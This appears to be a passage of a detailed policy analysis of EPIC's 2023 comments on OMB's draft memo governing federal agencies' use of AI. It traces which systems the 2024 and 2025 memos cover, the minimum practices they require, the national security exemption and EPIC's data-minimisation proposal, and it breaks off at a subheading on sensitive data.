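# EPIC's comments on the draft White House rules for federal agency use of AI

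## The draft memo, EPIC's filing and the two memos that followed

On 5 December 2023 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy research and advocacy group in Washington, filed 35 pages of comments on draft rules for how US federal agencies may use artificial intelligence. The draft came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding policy to federal agencies and reviews their budgets. EPIC largely supported the draft and used most of the filing to ask OMB to go further, by covering more systems and giving agencies stronger reasons to comply. OMB issued the final version, M-24-10 (the 2024 memo), on 28 March 2024. On 3 April 2025, under a new president, OMB replaced it with M-25-21 (the 2025 memo).

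### What an OMB memo is, and where this one got its force

An OMB memo is an instruction to the heads of federal agencies. It has no direct force over companies or the public. A vendor meets it second-hand, through the contract terms an agency insists on and the documents an agency asks for. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, treat such memos as "intermediate instruments" whose importance often goes unnoticed. (Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while working at the White House, so she isn't a disinterested judge of its weight.)

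OMB's draft memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, covered nearly the whole executive branch, including the departments, the military departments, government corporations and the independent regulators. It did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, and it exempted the intelligence agencies from its risk rules.

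OMB drew on two acts of Congress and one executive order for the draft memo. Under the AI in Government Act of 2020, OMB must send agency heads a memo on their use of AI and update it periodically, and agencies must publish plans for complying. Under the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, most agencies must keep an inventory of their AI uses. The same act has OMB address "any other issue or concern" that its director finds relevant to appropriate use and the protection of privacy and government data. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the draft came out. The order required agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers and excluded national security systems from OMB's guidance. The difference between the sources became important in 2025, because a president acting alone can revoke an executive order but not a statute.

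One commenter doubted that OMB had the power to make an agency stop using an AI system. OMB wrote in its published response to comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), that both acts supported the requirement. It also cited its much older authority to set binding policy on agencies' information technology.

### The draft of November 2023

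The first of the draft's three main parts dealt with governance. Every agency had 60 days to name a Chief AI Officer, who would be responsible for its AI use, and 180 days to publish a compliance plan. The large agencies listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act also had to set up an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy secretary, that would meet at least quarterly. Most agencies had to send OMB a yearly list of their AI uses, called an AI use case inventory, and publish a version of it.

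OMB gave the Chief AI Officer the slightly odd job of finding good uses for AI and promoting its "opportunities and benefits" inside the agency and in public, while also running the risk programme and deciding when a system could have a waiver from the rules.

The second part, on innovation, was mostly advice, but it required large agencies to publish within a year a strategy for removing barriers to the responsible use of AI. OMB also recommended that agencies improve their computing infrastructure and data, hire more AI specialists, and look for useful applications of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

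Most of the draft's force lay in its third part, on risk management. OMB defined two regulated categories there:

- **Rights-impacting AI** is AI whose output serves as a basis for decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services.
- **Safety-impacting AI** is AI that could meaningfully affect human life and well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets.

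Agencies had to carry out a set of "minimum practices" for systems in either category, including an impact assessment and a test in real-world conditions. An agency that had not done so by 1 August 2024, and had no extension or waiver, had to stop using the system. These requirements did not apply to AI in neither category. Much of the argument in EPIC's filing depends on this gap between heavy requirements and none.

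### The consultation

OMB published its *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) in the Federal Register on 3 November and accepted comments until 5 December. It asked the public eight questions. Two were about the new officers and governance bodies, and two were about how OMB could best advance responsible innovation and how agencies should take advantage of generative AI. The other four covered the lists of regulated uses, the minimum practices, help with contracts, and what the inventories should make public.

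OMB counted 208 written submissions. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported more than 250 comments totaling roughly 2,000 pages, including some from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. That figure came from an interview with Conrad Stosz, OMB's director of AI. Neither source explains the difference, but OMB's count is the official one.

### What EPIC brought to its filing

EPIC was founded in 1994 and works through research, advocacy and lawsuits. Before 2023 it had sued the Justice Department for documents on the risk scores used in criminal cases, and the Department of Homeland Security over a programme meant to predict whether a person would commit a crime. Its comments on the draft, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), draw throughout on two pieces of earlier work.

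The first is *Outsourced & Automated*, a 2023 study for which EPIC reviewed 621 government AI contracts. Few gave the agency strong control over its data or required an audit of the system. In several cases the agency had left the vendor to run the system entirely, so its own officials would struggle to explain a given output. Some contracts locked agencies in for years. EPIC also found a handful of better clauses. In one, the Illinois employment department took sole ownership of everything its vendor produced under the contract. In another, Michigan had Deloitte deposit source code with an outside agent who could check it at the state's request.

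Michigan's unemployment agency abandoned a $47 million system called MiDAS after litigation revealed thousands of false fraud allegations, and the state then paid Deloitte $59 million for a replacement. These are state contracts, and the federal government has more buying power and usually more expertise. The study is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong when a public body buys AI, but weaker evidence of how often federal purchases go wrong.

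The second piece of work is a series of lawsuits about privacy impact assessments. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to complete an assessment before it acquires technology that handles identifiable information. EPIC wrote that several agencies had failed to produce or publish them, including the FBI, the Census Bureau and the Postal Service. It cited its cases against the three without giving their outcomes. Still, EPIC reasonably concluded that, because agencies had skipped assessments the law had required for two decades, there was no reason to expect better compliance with an OMB memo unless somebody checked.

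### What the filing asked for

When it announced the filing, EPIC (2023) commended OMB for a "strong step". The comments open by welcoming the impact assessments, independent testing, staff training, plain-language public notice, consultation with affected groups and the right to opt out in favour of a human. EPIC also backed the inventories, the rule that agencies must stop using AI whose risks they cannot reduce, and the attention to procurement.

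EPIC's main worry was that the minimum practices were demanding enough to give agencies and contractors a motive to avoid them, either by deciding that a borderline system fell outside both categories or by granting waivers freely. The longest of the filing's four parts, on strengthening the draft, deals mostly with preventing this. The third part concerns transparency and enforcement, and in the fourth EPIC asks for a narrow reading of the national security exemption.

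EPIC was more critical in the second part, headed "Agencies should not adopt AI solely for AI's sake", where it objected to OMB promoting one kind of technology at all. OMB had asked how agencies should take advantage of generative AI, and EPIC answered that OMB should delete or substantially rewrite the paragraph encouraging them to. It also wanted OMB to delete the phrase about removing barriers to AI or change it to focus on safeguards, and wanted Chief AI Officers to explain proposed uses in plain language instead of advocating the benefits of AI. EPIC wrote that the innovation section "does work for AI companies by legitimizing the use and development of AI".

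The evidence for this part is uneven. EPIC cited a federal study of 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers, in which most of the algorithms performed differently across demographic groups. That is a strong reason for care with facial recognition, but it doesn't show that OMB should be neutral about AI in general. The filing's complaints about generative AI's accuracy concern GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, which were in use in 2023. The simpler argument is better: an agency should start from a problem and then ask whether AI fits it.

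The filing closes with five requests. EPIC wanted OMB to use its budget and oversight powers to:

1. enforce compliance with the memo;
2. refine the impact assessments and inventories, for more types of AI system;
3. limit the personal data that agencies collect and use for AI, and revive privacy impact assessments;
4. encourage AI only where it meets a need the agency has already defined;
5. monitor national security systems, and apply the risk rules when agencies use them for other purposes.

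### The 2024 memo

OMB released the final memo and its response to comments on 28 March 2024. MeriTalk judged that the final text stayed close to the draft. OMB moved the August deadline to 1 December 2024 after many commenters called it too aggressive. This was the most visible change of date, and EPIC had not requested it.

The response sorts the comments by topic and does not name who sent them. When a change matches something EPIC asked for, EPIC may have caused it, another of the 200-odd submissions may have, or OMB may have planned it already. OMB summarised and rejected a proposal that agencies should document spending dedicated funds "directly and solely toward AI risk management". Those exact words appear in EPIC's filing, so OMB's staff probably read it.

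EPIC wanted the memo to contain less encouragement of AI, but the final version contained, if anything, a little more. OMB answered the general complaint by noting that the draft already told agencies to use evidence to decide whether AI suited a task. It also added text encouraging AI for public purposes, such as making services more accessible and reducing food insecurity. Elsewhere in the response, OMB said that both statute and the executive order required it to promote AI innovation, which it called "a core objective" of the memo.

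Even so, EPIC was pleased with the result. In *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024), a statement it released that day, EPIC said the guidance went further than most US regulation of AI and promoted practices EPIC had advocated. It welcomed the added reporting on waivers and the wider consultation of affected communities. It was less happy that OMB had only recommended extra care in buying biometric identification systems, which EPIC had long wanted banned.

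EPIC listed three remaining faults: the regulated categories covered only AI that served as the "principal basis" for a decision, oversight of waivers and of agencies' own classifications was too loose, and national security and military AI needed more scrutiny. EPIC had raised versions of all three in its filing, though the words "principal basis" were new.

### The 2025 replacement

President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 23 January 2025, and OMB began revising the memo to carry it out. On 6 March EPIC and twelve other organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to OMB's director, Russell Vought. In 2023 EPIC had wanted OMB to add to the draft, but in this letter, ACLU's *Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, and Memorandum M-24-10* (2025),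 it asked OMB to keep the inventories, with their related public notices, and the minimum practices. EPIC (2025) referred to its earlier comments in its own announcement, but the letter repeats almost none of their demands.

The signatories argued partly from Trump's own record. In Executive Order 13960, issued in December 2020 during his first term, Trump had set up the first AI inventories and told agencies to use AI in ways that protected privacy and civil rights. The signatories also argued from statute, where their case was stronger for inventories, which Congress had plainly required, than for risk requirements. The passage on risk that the ACLU and its co-signatories quoted from the AI in Government Act has OMB identify "best practices" for dealing with discriminatory impact and unintended consequences. A best practice falls short of an order to stop using a system, so OMB had more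 room to cut the risk requirements.

On 3 April, OMB issued the 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which rescinded and replaced the 2024 memo. The White House (2025) announced it together with a revised procurement policy. The new memo cut less than the coalition might have feared. It kept Chief AI Officers, compliance plans and inventories. It also kept minimum practices, which now apply to a single category called high-impact AI.

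The tone changed a great deal, with OMB telling agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". This was close to the opposite of what EPIC had asked for in the second part of its filing.

Outside readers disagreed about how much had been lost. Brookings, a Washington think tank, titled its article *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* and noted that agencies now had until April 2026 to comply. Federation of American Scientists staff likewise found elements similar to the earlier guidance, in a "more flexible, agency-driven model". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which had signed the March letter with EPIC, was much less satisfied. In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, its communications manager, Wildgen, called the memo strong in some areas but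 objected to the lack of explicit civil rights guidance and transparency measures. These judgements are compatible, because the new guidance kept most of the 2024 memo's procedures, while a civil rights group had reason to care more about what agencies must look for when they follow them.

As of December 2026, M-25-21 still appears to be in force, with no public sign of an amendment or a successor. OMB's instructions for the inventories, *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), cite it as one of the authorities that require agencies to report. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a separate OMB memo issued in December 2025, requires new terms in contracts for large language models. It lapses after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

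Agencies are still working out what the risk rules reach. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category needing closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The following month Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order left the existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?*

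## Which AI systems the rules cover

In the draft and both later memos, OMB let each agency decide which of its AI systems belonged in a regulated category, and the agency had to follow the minimum practices only for those systems. Most of EPIC's requests about coverage were meant to reduce what an agency could gain by misclassifying a system.

### How a system enters or leaves the categories

Under the draft, an official first had to decide whether the software counted as AI. OMB took a broad definition from the 2019 defence authorisation act, covering machine learning and generative AI, and added that technical complexity was irrelevant. But it excluded software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". A program that applies a fixed formula to decide who receives a benefit therefore falls outside the memo, however much harm a mistake in the formula would do. Some commenters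 wanted OMB to cover all automated decision systems. OMB refused because such systems do not always rely on AI, according to its response to comments, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2024). It kept the exclusion in 2024 and 2025.

If the software was AI, the official compared it with the definitions of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. The first covered AI whose output "serves as a basis for decision or action" with a significant effect on people. The second was looser because it required only the potential to "meaningfully impact" safety and did not mention a decision.

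OMB also wrote two lists of eleven purposes each, one presumed to affect safety and the other rights. The safety list included dams, nuclear reactors, moving vehicles and industrial waste. The rights list included licence plate readers, asylum decisions, tenant screening, hiring, benefit eligibility and child custody. The presumption applied when an agency used AI to "control or meaningfully influence the outcomes" of a listed activity. Agencies could add purposes, and they still had to apply the rules to an unlisted system if it met the definition of safety-impacting or rights-impacting AI.

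The Chief AI Officer could exclude a listed use by deciding that the particular system did not meet the definition. This required a documented risk assessment of the system in its context and a report to OMB within 30 days. Agencies also had to check unlisted uses against the definitions, but OMB prescribed no assessment or report for them, so a use that OMB had not thought to list could stay outside the rules with much less documentation.

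### How the wording changed

The table sets out the main tests in the three texts.

| | Draft, November 2023 | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role the output must play in a decision | "a basis" (rights-impacting AI only) | "a principal basis" | "a principal basis" |
| When the presumption applies to a listed purpose | AI controls or "meaningfully" influences the outcome | AI controls or "significantly" influences the outcome | AI is "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action |
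| Length of the lists | 11 safety, 11 rights | 14 safety, 14 rights | 15 in one list |
| Who can take a listed use out | The Chief AI Officer, after a risk assessment, reporting to OMB | The same, with no power to delegate | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing |

The word "principal" narrows what the rules cover. A risk score that a caseworker reads alongside five other documents is a basis for the decision, but the agency can plausibly deny that it is a principal one. The 2024 memo's safety definition also covered AI whose output directly "produces an action". Some commenters had complained that the draft definitions would cover innocuous uses, and OMB said its changes clarified the intended scope.

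OMB also narrowed the definition of rights-impacting AI. The draft covered effects on an individual or a community, but the 2024 memo covered only decisions about "a specific individual or entity". A forecast of crime in a neighbourhood would probably not meet that definition, yet OMB kept crime forecasting on the list of uses presumed to affect rights.

In 2024, OMB added more uses to the lists, including gunshot detection by police and the copying of a person's voice or likeness without consent. When commenters proposed additions, OMB considered whether a federal agency was likely to use AI that way, whether the use was specific enough for risk measures to address, and whether the lists already covered it.

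In the 2025 memo, OMB's change to the list may matter more than its merger of the two categories. Under the 2024 memo, a listed use that significantly influenced an outcome was presumed to be covered even if its output was not the principal basis for the decision, and the agency had to document a reason to exclude it. Since 2025, the same "principal basis" test has applied to both the list and the definition, so the list is mostly a guide to which subjects officials should look at. OMB also dropped the entries on education and child custody. It did specify that a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the Chief AI Officer certifies them.

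### Why EPIC expected narrow readings

Because the minimum practices applied only to AI systems in the defined categories, EPIC expected agencies to read the definitions narrowly and vendors to market their products in ways that avoided scrutiny. The memo was still a draft, so EPIC had no example of an agency doing this under it. EPIC based its argument on the incentive to avoid the practices and on agencies' poor record with privacy impact assessments.

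The Office of Personnel Management's narrow advice on hiring software is the kind of reading EPIC had in mind, since the 2025 list includes pre-employment screening for federal jobs. The advice doesn't prove bad faith, because the "principal basis" test lets an agency read the rules this way in good faith. That is arguably the larger problem.

EPIC gave the example of software that writes notices to people applying for public benefits or loans. The notices might ask for a missing document, announce a decision or explain how to appeal. EPIC conceded that such software may not directly influence the outcome. But a late, wrong or missing notice can stop an applicant from sending the right papers or appealing in time.

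Suppose an agency uses a language model to write these notices (software that only fills in a fixed template would not count as AI). Under the draft, it is hard to call the notice "a basis" for the decision, because no official consults it when deciding the claim, though sending it is arguably an action affecting access to benefits. The list provides a better argument for coverage, since it includes benefit eligibility, and a notice with the wrong deadline can "meaningfully influence" whether someone gets the money. Coverage is therefore arguable, and the agency would decide whether the rules apply.

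In the 2024 memo, OMB added "the ability to apply for" government services to the interests that the rights definition protects. This strengthened the case for covering the software in the example, because a faulty notice damages that ability. But for the software to be covered, the notice now had to be a principal basis for a decision or action, or significantly influence a listed outcome. An agency that wanted to leave the software out therefore had a stronger case than before.

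In 2025 OMB moved the ability to apply for benefits from the definition to the list of uses. A listed use now counts only when the AI output is a principal basis for what the agency does. On an ordinary reading, the rules therefore don't cover the notice-writing software in EPIC's example, although the move to the list appears to favor covering it.

OMB treated translation differently. The draft list included AI that translates official communications in immigration cases, and the 2024 memo extended this to other settings where the person's response is legally binding. A translated letter decides nothing either, so OMB had evidently accepted that an error in communication can cost people their rights. Yet an agency could use AI to write a letter in English with no presumption that the rules applied, while AI that translated the same letter into Spanish might trigger one. One more entry on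 the list would have fixed this. (Translation is still on the 2025 list, though if officials take "principal basis" literally it will seldom qualify.)

### A basic assessment for every use

EPIC's main remedy was to require some risk management for all AI. Whenever an agency decided whether a system belonged in a category, it would have to record the system's purpose and limits, the data behind it, and any staff training or human oversight. EPIC argued that this would add little work, because the draft already told agencies to review every use and officials could hardly do that without gathering the same facts. Alternatively, it suggested adding AI questions to privacy impact assessments, whose contents OMB can set. It also wanted someone independent to check how agencies categorized their systems.

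This is a sensible proposal, though it would only have weakened the incentive to stay outside the categories. An agency could still have avoided the full set of minimum practices by classifying a system as low-risk, but a reviewer could have used the written record to challenge that classification. The amount of extra work would have depended on how short OMB kept the form, since agencies would have had to complete one for every spam filter and transcription tool.

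OMB did not respond directly to the idea. The closest it came was rejecting a scheme with high, limited and low risk tiers, like that of the European Union's AI Act, in favor of what it called "a more streamlined approach". Streamlining is a reason to have fewer tiers, but it doesn't explain why agencies should have no duties for systems in the lowest tier.

Other groups concentrated on agencies' decisions to exclude systems from the rules. Public Knowledge's *Big Tent Letter on OMB Comments* (2023) called for agencies to publish these decisions on their own websites and on AI.gov. The ACLU (2023) asked OMB to maintain or expand the list of presumed rights-impacting uses. In its 2024 memo, OMB added public summaries of decisions to exclude a listed use but did not add an independent check. The Brennan Center for Justice (2024), a law and policy institute at New York University, pointed out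 on the day the memo was released that the decisions were "not subject to external review".

The 2025 memo is further from EPIC's proposal. It sets no baseline for AI outside the high-impact category, and someone other than the officer who must be told of an exclusion may make it. OMB requires an independent reviewer within the agency only for impact assessments of systems the agency has already classified as high-impact.

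EPIC also wanted OMB to treat AI as rights-impacting whenever a system used sensitive personal data, such as children's data or data on race, sex or religion. All three texts instead classify a system by what the agency does with its output. EPIC's proposal would have been harder to evade but very broad, because ordinary personnel and benefit records are full of such data.

### Bans on four uses

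EPIC thought that no assessment would be enough for some AI systems. It urged OMB to prohibit emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, social scoring and one-to-many facial recognition, or at least to presume that they broke the rules. EPIC then gives reasons for three of these bans, but not for the one on social scoring.

EPIC objected to emotion recognition because it assumes that emotions are universal and that faces reliably reveal them, which EPIC said research had repeatedly disproved. It called biometric categorisation, which infers traits from physical features, a form of "digital phrenology" and pointed to companies that claimed to detect terrorist leanings or sexuality from a face. One of the papers EPIC cited, on detecting criminal tendencies from facial images, has since been retracted.

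One-to-many facial recognition compares a face with a database to find possible matches. One-to-one recognition checks whether two photographs, such as a selfie and the photo on a driving licence, show the same person. EPIC wrote that one-to-many systems had falsely identified people of colour "as criminals" at rates up to 100 times higher than for people of Eastern European descent.

The figure comes from a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2022), in which four senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate ID.me, a company that verifies applicants for government services. The senators cited tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and wrote that "many" algorithms have false match rates as much as 100 times higher for people from countries in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia than for people from Eastern Europe. They worried that Black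 and Asian Americans would lose benefits through false matches, and did not mention criminals. They used the figure to criticise one-to-many searches but did not state that it came from those searches in particular.

EPIC's sentence therefore goes further than its source. A ratio also doesn't show the actual error rates. A hundredfold gap could mean false match rates of one in ten million comparisons and one in a hundred thousand, or one in a thousand and one in ten. Even the lower pair is worrying in a large search, because a rate of one in a hundred thousand would produce about a hundred false matches in a database of ten million faces.

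EPIC also claimed that the harms of all these systems "cannot be corrected" without giving up the systems. This is most persuasive for emotion recognition, because better training data won't help if a face does not reveal what a person feels. The evidence on facial recognition is against the claim. The senators wrote of many algorithms, and the federal study that EPIC cited elsewhere found demographic differences in most of those it tested. Neither statement covers every algorithm, so an agency may be able to reduce the problem by choosing and testing its software carefully.

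EPIC had a better argument for a ban in the senators' other complaint, that one-to-many searches put millions of innocent people in a permanent digital line-up. Greater accuracy would not answer that objection, and technical tests cannot settle whether finding a suspect or a missing person is worth the intrusion.

OMB rejected all bans because the memo already instructed agencies not to use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks, and because a ban would rule out beneficial uses. This position is reasonable for facial recognition but weak for emotion recognition, which EPIC argued does not work. It also leaves the agency that wants the system to weigh the benefits against the risks.

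OMB expanded the presumed list instead of imposing a ban. Its response describes a new entry for biometric identification of suspects, known criminals, missing persons and victims, and for one-to-many identification in publicly accessible spaces. In the 2024 memo, that entry covers only one-to-many identification in publicly accessible spaces, while a separate law enforcement entry covers biometric identification generally. The draft had already listed facial matching by police, so the main addition was one-to-many identification in public places by agencies outside law enforcement. The draft had also listed the kind of check that worried the senators, at the login to a benefits website.

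In 2025, OMB kept both biometric entries on the list but removed emotion detection. An emotion detector can still be high-impact if it meets the general definition, but an agency that decides it doesn't no longer has to record why. OMB never listed biometric categorisation or social scoring by name.

### The national security exemption, use by use

The draft rules exempt AI that is part of a national security system, even if it plainly affects rights. The statutory definition of such a system includes any information system whose function, operation or use "involves intelligence activities". EPIC feared "a loophole that could swallow the rule" if agencies applied this definition to ordinary systems with a small intelligence role.

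EPIC's main example was the State Department's Consular Consolidated Database, which holds records and biometric data on US citizens and foreigners and provides access to the department's facial recognition system. EPIC cited a 2016 press report that counted more than 290 million passport-related records and 184 million visa records. Consular staff use the database mainly for routine decisions about visas, passports and other services. Intelligence agencies can also access it under sharing agreements, many of which EPIC had obtained through a public records lawsuit. A broad reading of the exemption could exclude the whole database from the rules because these agencies have access to it.

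EPIC asked OMB to apply the exemption to each use of a system instead of the whole system. The rules would then apply when the State Department ran facial recognition on a visa applicant, but not when the National Security Agency searched the same system. Agencies would also have to justify each exemption to OMB. EPIC used the database as an example of what a broad reading would permit, and did not show that the State Department had ever claimed the exemption for it.

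OMB replied that it could not cover AI in national security systems because Executive Order 14110 had excluded it from the guidance and assigned it to a separate National Security Memorandum. OMB added that federal law limits the grounds for designating a system as a national security system, and that the designation brings strict cybersecurity controls, so agencies would not use it lightly.

This is a good answer to commenters who wanted national security systems included, but a weaker one to EPIC, which had accepted the exemption and asked which systems it covered. The order did not settle whether a visa database counts as a national security system because an intelligence agency consults it. The point about cybersecurity is fair, since those controls make that classification less attractive, but they do not protect a visa applicant from a false match.

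The Brennan Center for Justice (2023) made the broader demand that OMB end the wholesale exemption of national security systems and the intelligence agencies, and subject them to comparable testing and oversight. It argued that the Advancing American AI Act excused intelligence agencies only from publishing inventories, so OMB had gone further than Congress required by also excusing them from the minimum practices. OMB, however, read the act as giving it no authority over those agencies.

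The Brennan Center's main example was the FBI, which uses facial recognition for both criminal investigations and intelligence. Congress's auditors had faulted the bureau for inadequate accuracy testing and for not requiring training for agents who used outside facial recognition services, which left 95 percent of them untrained. By statute, only the FBI's "intelligence elements" belong to the intelligence community, but the Brennan Center noted that in practice the FBI and the Director of National Intelligence include the whole bureau. EPIC's approach would bring the FBI's criminal investigations under the rules only if OMB also rejected that broader reading, and the bureau's intelligence work would stay exempt either way. The Brennan Center wanted safeguards for both kinds of work.

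OMB changed neither exemption in 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the main legal reason OMB had given for leaving out national security systems. OMB still kept both exemptions in its 2025 memo. That memo still has no explicit rule for systems that serve both civilian and intelligence purposes.

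## What agencies must do before and while using AI

Once an agency placed a system in a regulated category, it had to carry out the minimum practices or stop using the system. EPIC welcomed the practices and mostly wanted to add to them. Its largest proposed addition was a limit on the personal data agencies could use for AI. OMB did not adopt this limit.

### The practices in the draft

OMB's draft required agencies to take three steps before using the AI. They first had to write an AI impact assessment recording the system's purpose, its expected benefits, whom it might harm, how it might fail and what data went into it. Where possible, they had to quantify the benefits, such as a shorter wait or a lower cost. An agency could not use the AI unless the benefits "meaningfully" outweighed the risks.

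The agency then had to test the system in conditions as close as possible to real use. Finally, someone not directly involved in developing the system had to review the assessment and the test results. The reviewer could be the agency's own Chief AI Officer, so the review had to be independent of the developers but not of the agency.

While the system was in use, the agency had to watch for declining performance and for new effects on rights or safety. People had to review the system at least once a year and test it again each time. The agency also had to reduce any new risks, make sure a human considered high-risk decisions, and train the staff who acted on the output. The training covered automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. The system's entry in the public inventory had to explain in plain language what it did.

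Agencies had further duties when they used rights-impacting AI. Before using a system, an agency had to check whether it relied on protected characteristics such as race, or on proxies for them. The agency also had to test for significant differences in performance between demographic groups and consult the people affected. Once the system was in use, the agency had to keep monitoring for discrimination and, where practicable, tell people when AI had meaningfully influenced a decision against them. Those people could ask for human review and a remedy. The agency also had to let people choose a human alternative where practicable.

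The table compares these practices with those in the two later memos. The 2025 column follows AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), a plain-text copy in a database of AI policies.

| Practice in the draft | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Kept, with more on how data was collected and prepared | Kept, with a cost analysis and a signature accepting the risk |
| Real-world testing | Kept, with other methods if the agency cannot see the code | Kept as pre-deployment testing |
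| Independent evaluation | Kept | Reduced to a review of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring and yearly human review | Kept as two practices | Kept, but human review is "periodic" and "where feasible" |
| Reducing new risks | Kept | Merged into monitoring |
| Staff training | Kept | Kept |
| Human oversight | Kept, with a fail-safe where nobody can step in at once | Kept, with a fail-safe when practicable |
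| Public notice | Kept, with notice to people using the service | Dropped as a practice, though inventories remain |
| Bias testing and monitoring | Kept, with a narrower duty to stop | No separate practice; covered partly by the assessment and monitoring |
| Consulting affected groups | Kept, with wider public feedback | Reduced to an option to submit feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice to people harmed | Kept for adverse decisions | Dropped |
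| Human review and appeal | Kept, where practicable | Kept, when appropriate |
| Opt-out | Kept, with exemptions for fraud, cybersecurity and criminal investigations | Dropped, except in pilots when possible |

Under the draft, agencies that found a harmful disparity before using a tool were not to use it unless they could adequately reduce the disparity. In the final 2024 version, OMB still told agencies to reduce disparities, but required them to stop only if they could not deal with the risk of *unlawful* discrimination.

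The loss of individual notice in 2025 probably matters most to people who have been refused a benefit. Other laws may still entitle them to be told of the refusal and to appeal it. But they are less likely to challenge the model if they don't know it produced the evidence, which makes the right to appeal less useful.

OMB's 2025 list of practices also drops the test that benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks. Instead, an official signs to accept the risk. OMB told agencies to place that decision at "the lowest appropriate level" and encouraged them to choose someone accountable for the results of the AI's use. This identifies a responsible person, but the person who decides that the risks are acceptable may be someone whose programme needs the system.

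### What data an agency may use

The draft impact assessment required an agency to document how its data was "relevant to the task being automated" and could reasonably be expected to be useful. EPIC wanted the agency to show instead that the data was "necessary and proportional" to the task and to the AI's purpose. This test is stricter, because a developer can usually find some use for more data even when it isn't necessary.

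EPIC also proposed limiting the data agencies use for AI, an approach privacy lawyers call data minimisation. Unless a law required otherwise, agencies would be allowed to collect, process, buy or transfer only data that was reasonably necessary and proportionate to a lawful purpose that benefited the people the data described. EPIC cited the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 House bill, as a source for this approach.

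EPIC included purchases because data brokers build and sell many of the systems that governments use to detect fraud, score risks and verify identities. It argued that the amount of personal data was itself a risk, even if every record was accurate, because more data gives thieves more to steal and officials more to misuse. It also asserted that most government uses of AI could work without sending personal data to private vendors or reusing it for unrelated purposes. It illustrated this claim with an agency building its own system but offered no survey of actual uses.

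#### One fraud detector under both tests

Suppose a benefits agency wants a model that scores claims for possible fraud. The draft listed fraud detection among the uses presumed to affect rights, so the minimum practices would apply. The agency tests the model on 100 past cases of proven fraud. The model flags 80 of them using only the agency's own applications, wage reports and payment records. It flags 88 when the agency adds address histories bought from a data broker, and 89 when it also adds shopping records.

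Both purchases pass the draft's test because each is relevant to fraud and improves the result, if only slightly. The agency would still have to document where the data came from, whether the source was reliable and how it controlled errors, but these requirements don't oblige it to consider doing without the data.

EPIC's test would require the agency to justify each purchase. The agency could make a fair case for buying address histories if eligibility depends on where a claimant lives and it has no less intrusive way to check. The case for buying shopping records looks much weaker, since the agency would be getting details of every claimant's shopping to catch one more case in a hundred. A proper comparison would also count honest claimants wrongly flagged, which could change the answer for either purchase. EPIC did not say how large a gain would justify how much intrusion, so two officials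 could apply its test to the same figures and disagree, though they would at least have to give reasons.

The phrase about benefiting the people whose data is used causes more trouble because, read strictly, it could forbid most fraud detection that no statute requires. Honest claimants may benefit if fraud does not drain the fund, but a person whom the model correctly identifies as a fraudster does not. EPIC probably meant a benefit to claimants as a group, but it would have needed to write that into the rule.

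OMB did not directly answer the proposal. In 2024 it kept the old test almost word for word, so both purchases in this example would still pass. OMB also exempted systems used solely against fraud from the opt-out, because fraudsters would opt out. The agency would have had to notify a claimant if the AI led it to treat a transaction as fraudulent, subject to exceptions such as an active investigation.

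In 2025, OMB replaced the explicit relevance test with a summary of the data and its "fitness" for the AI's purpose. In the same memo, OMB said agencies' policies should favour models "built with less data" where possible. This is closer to data minimisation than anything OMB added in 2024. But it is an aim for agency policy and concerns how developers build a model, so it would do little to stop the agency in the example from buying shopping records.

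#### The objection from the other side

Other commenters thought that even the draft required too much documentation. According to OMB's response, they argued that agencies could not fully document hundreds of gigabytes of training data, and that vendors might have to reveal trade secrets. They suggested that agencies instead examine a system's outputs, or document only the data they added when adapting a vendor's model.

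EPIC's version of the necessity test is seriously difficult to apply to large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text, much of it scraped from the web. An agency can test whether a model summarises a claim file accurately, but it could hardly show that each part of the training text was necessary for that task. Applied strictly, the test might keep general-purpose models out of every regulated use. EPIC objected to scraping personal information for training, so it may not have minded this consequence, but it did not spell it out.

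OMB replied that agencies that could not get the data needed only "sufficient descriptive information", which a detailed summary could provide. But it refused to exempt vendors' data entirely, because research had shown that flawed training data affects how a system later performs. An agency that tested only outputs would discover those flaws one at a time, and only in the cases it thought to test.

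OMB could have made EPIC's idea workable by requiring agencies to justify the personal records they buy or feed into a system, while accepting a summary of the data the vendor used to train it. That would have covered the shopping records without requiring an impossible account of a language model's training.

#### Sensitive data and bias tests

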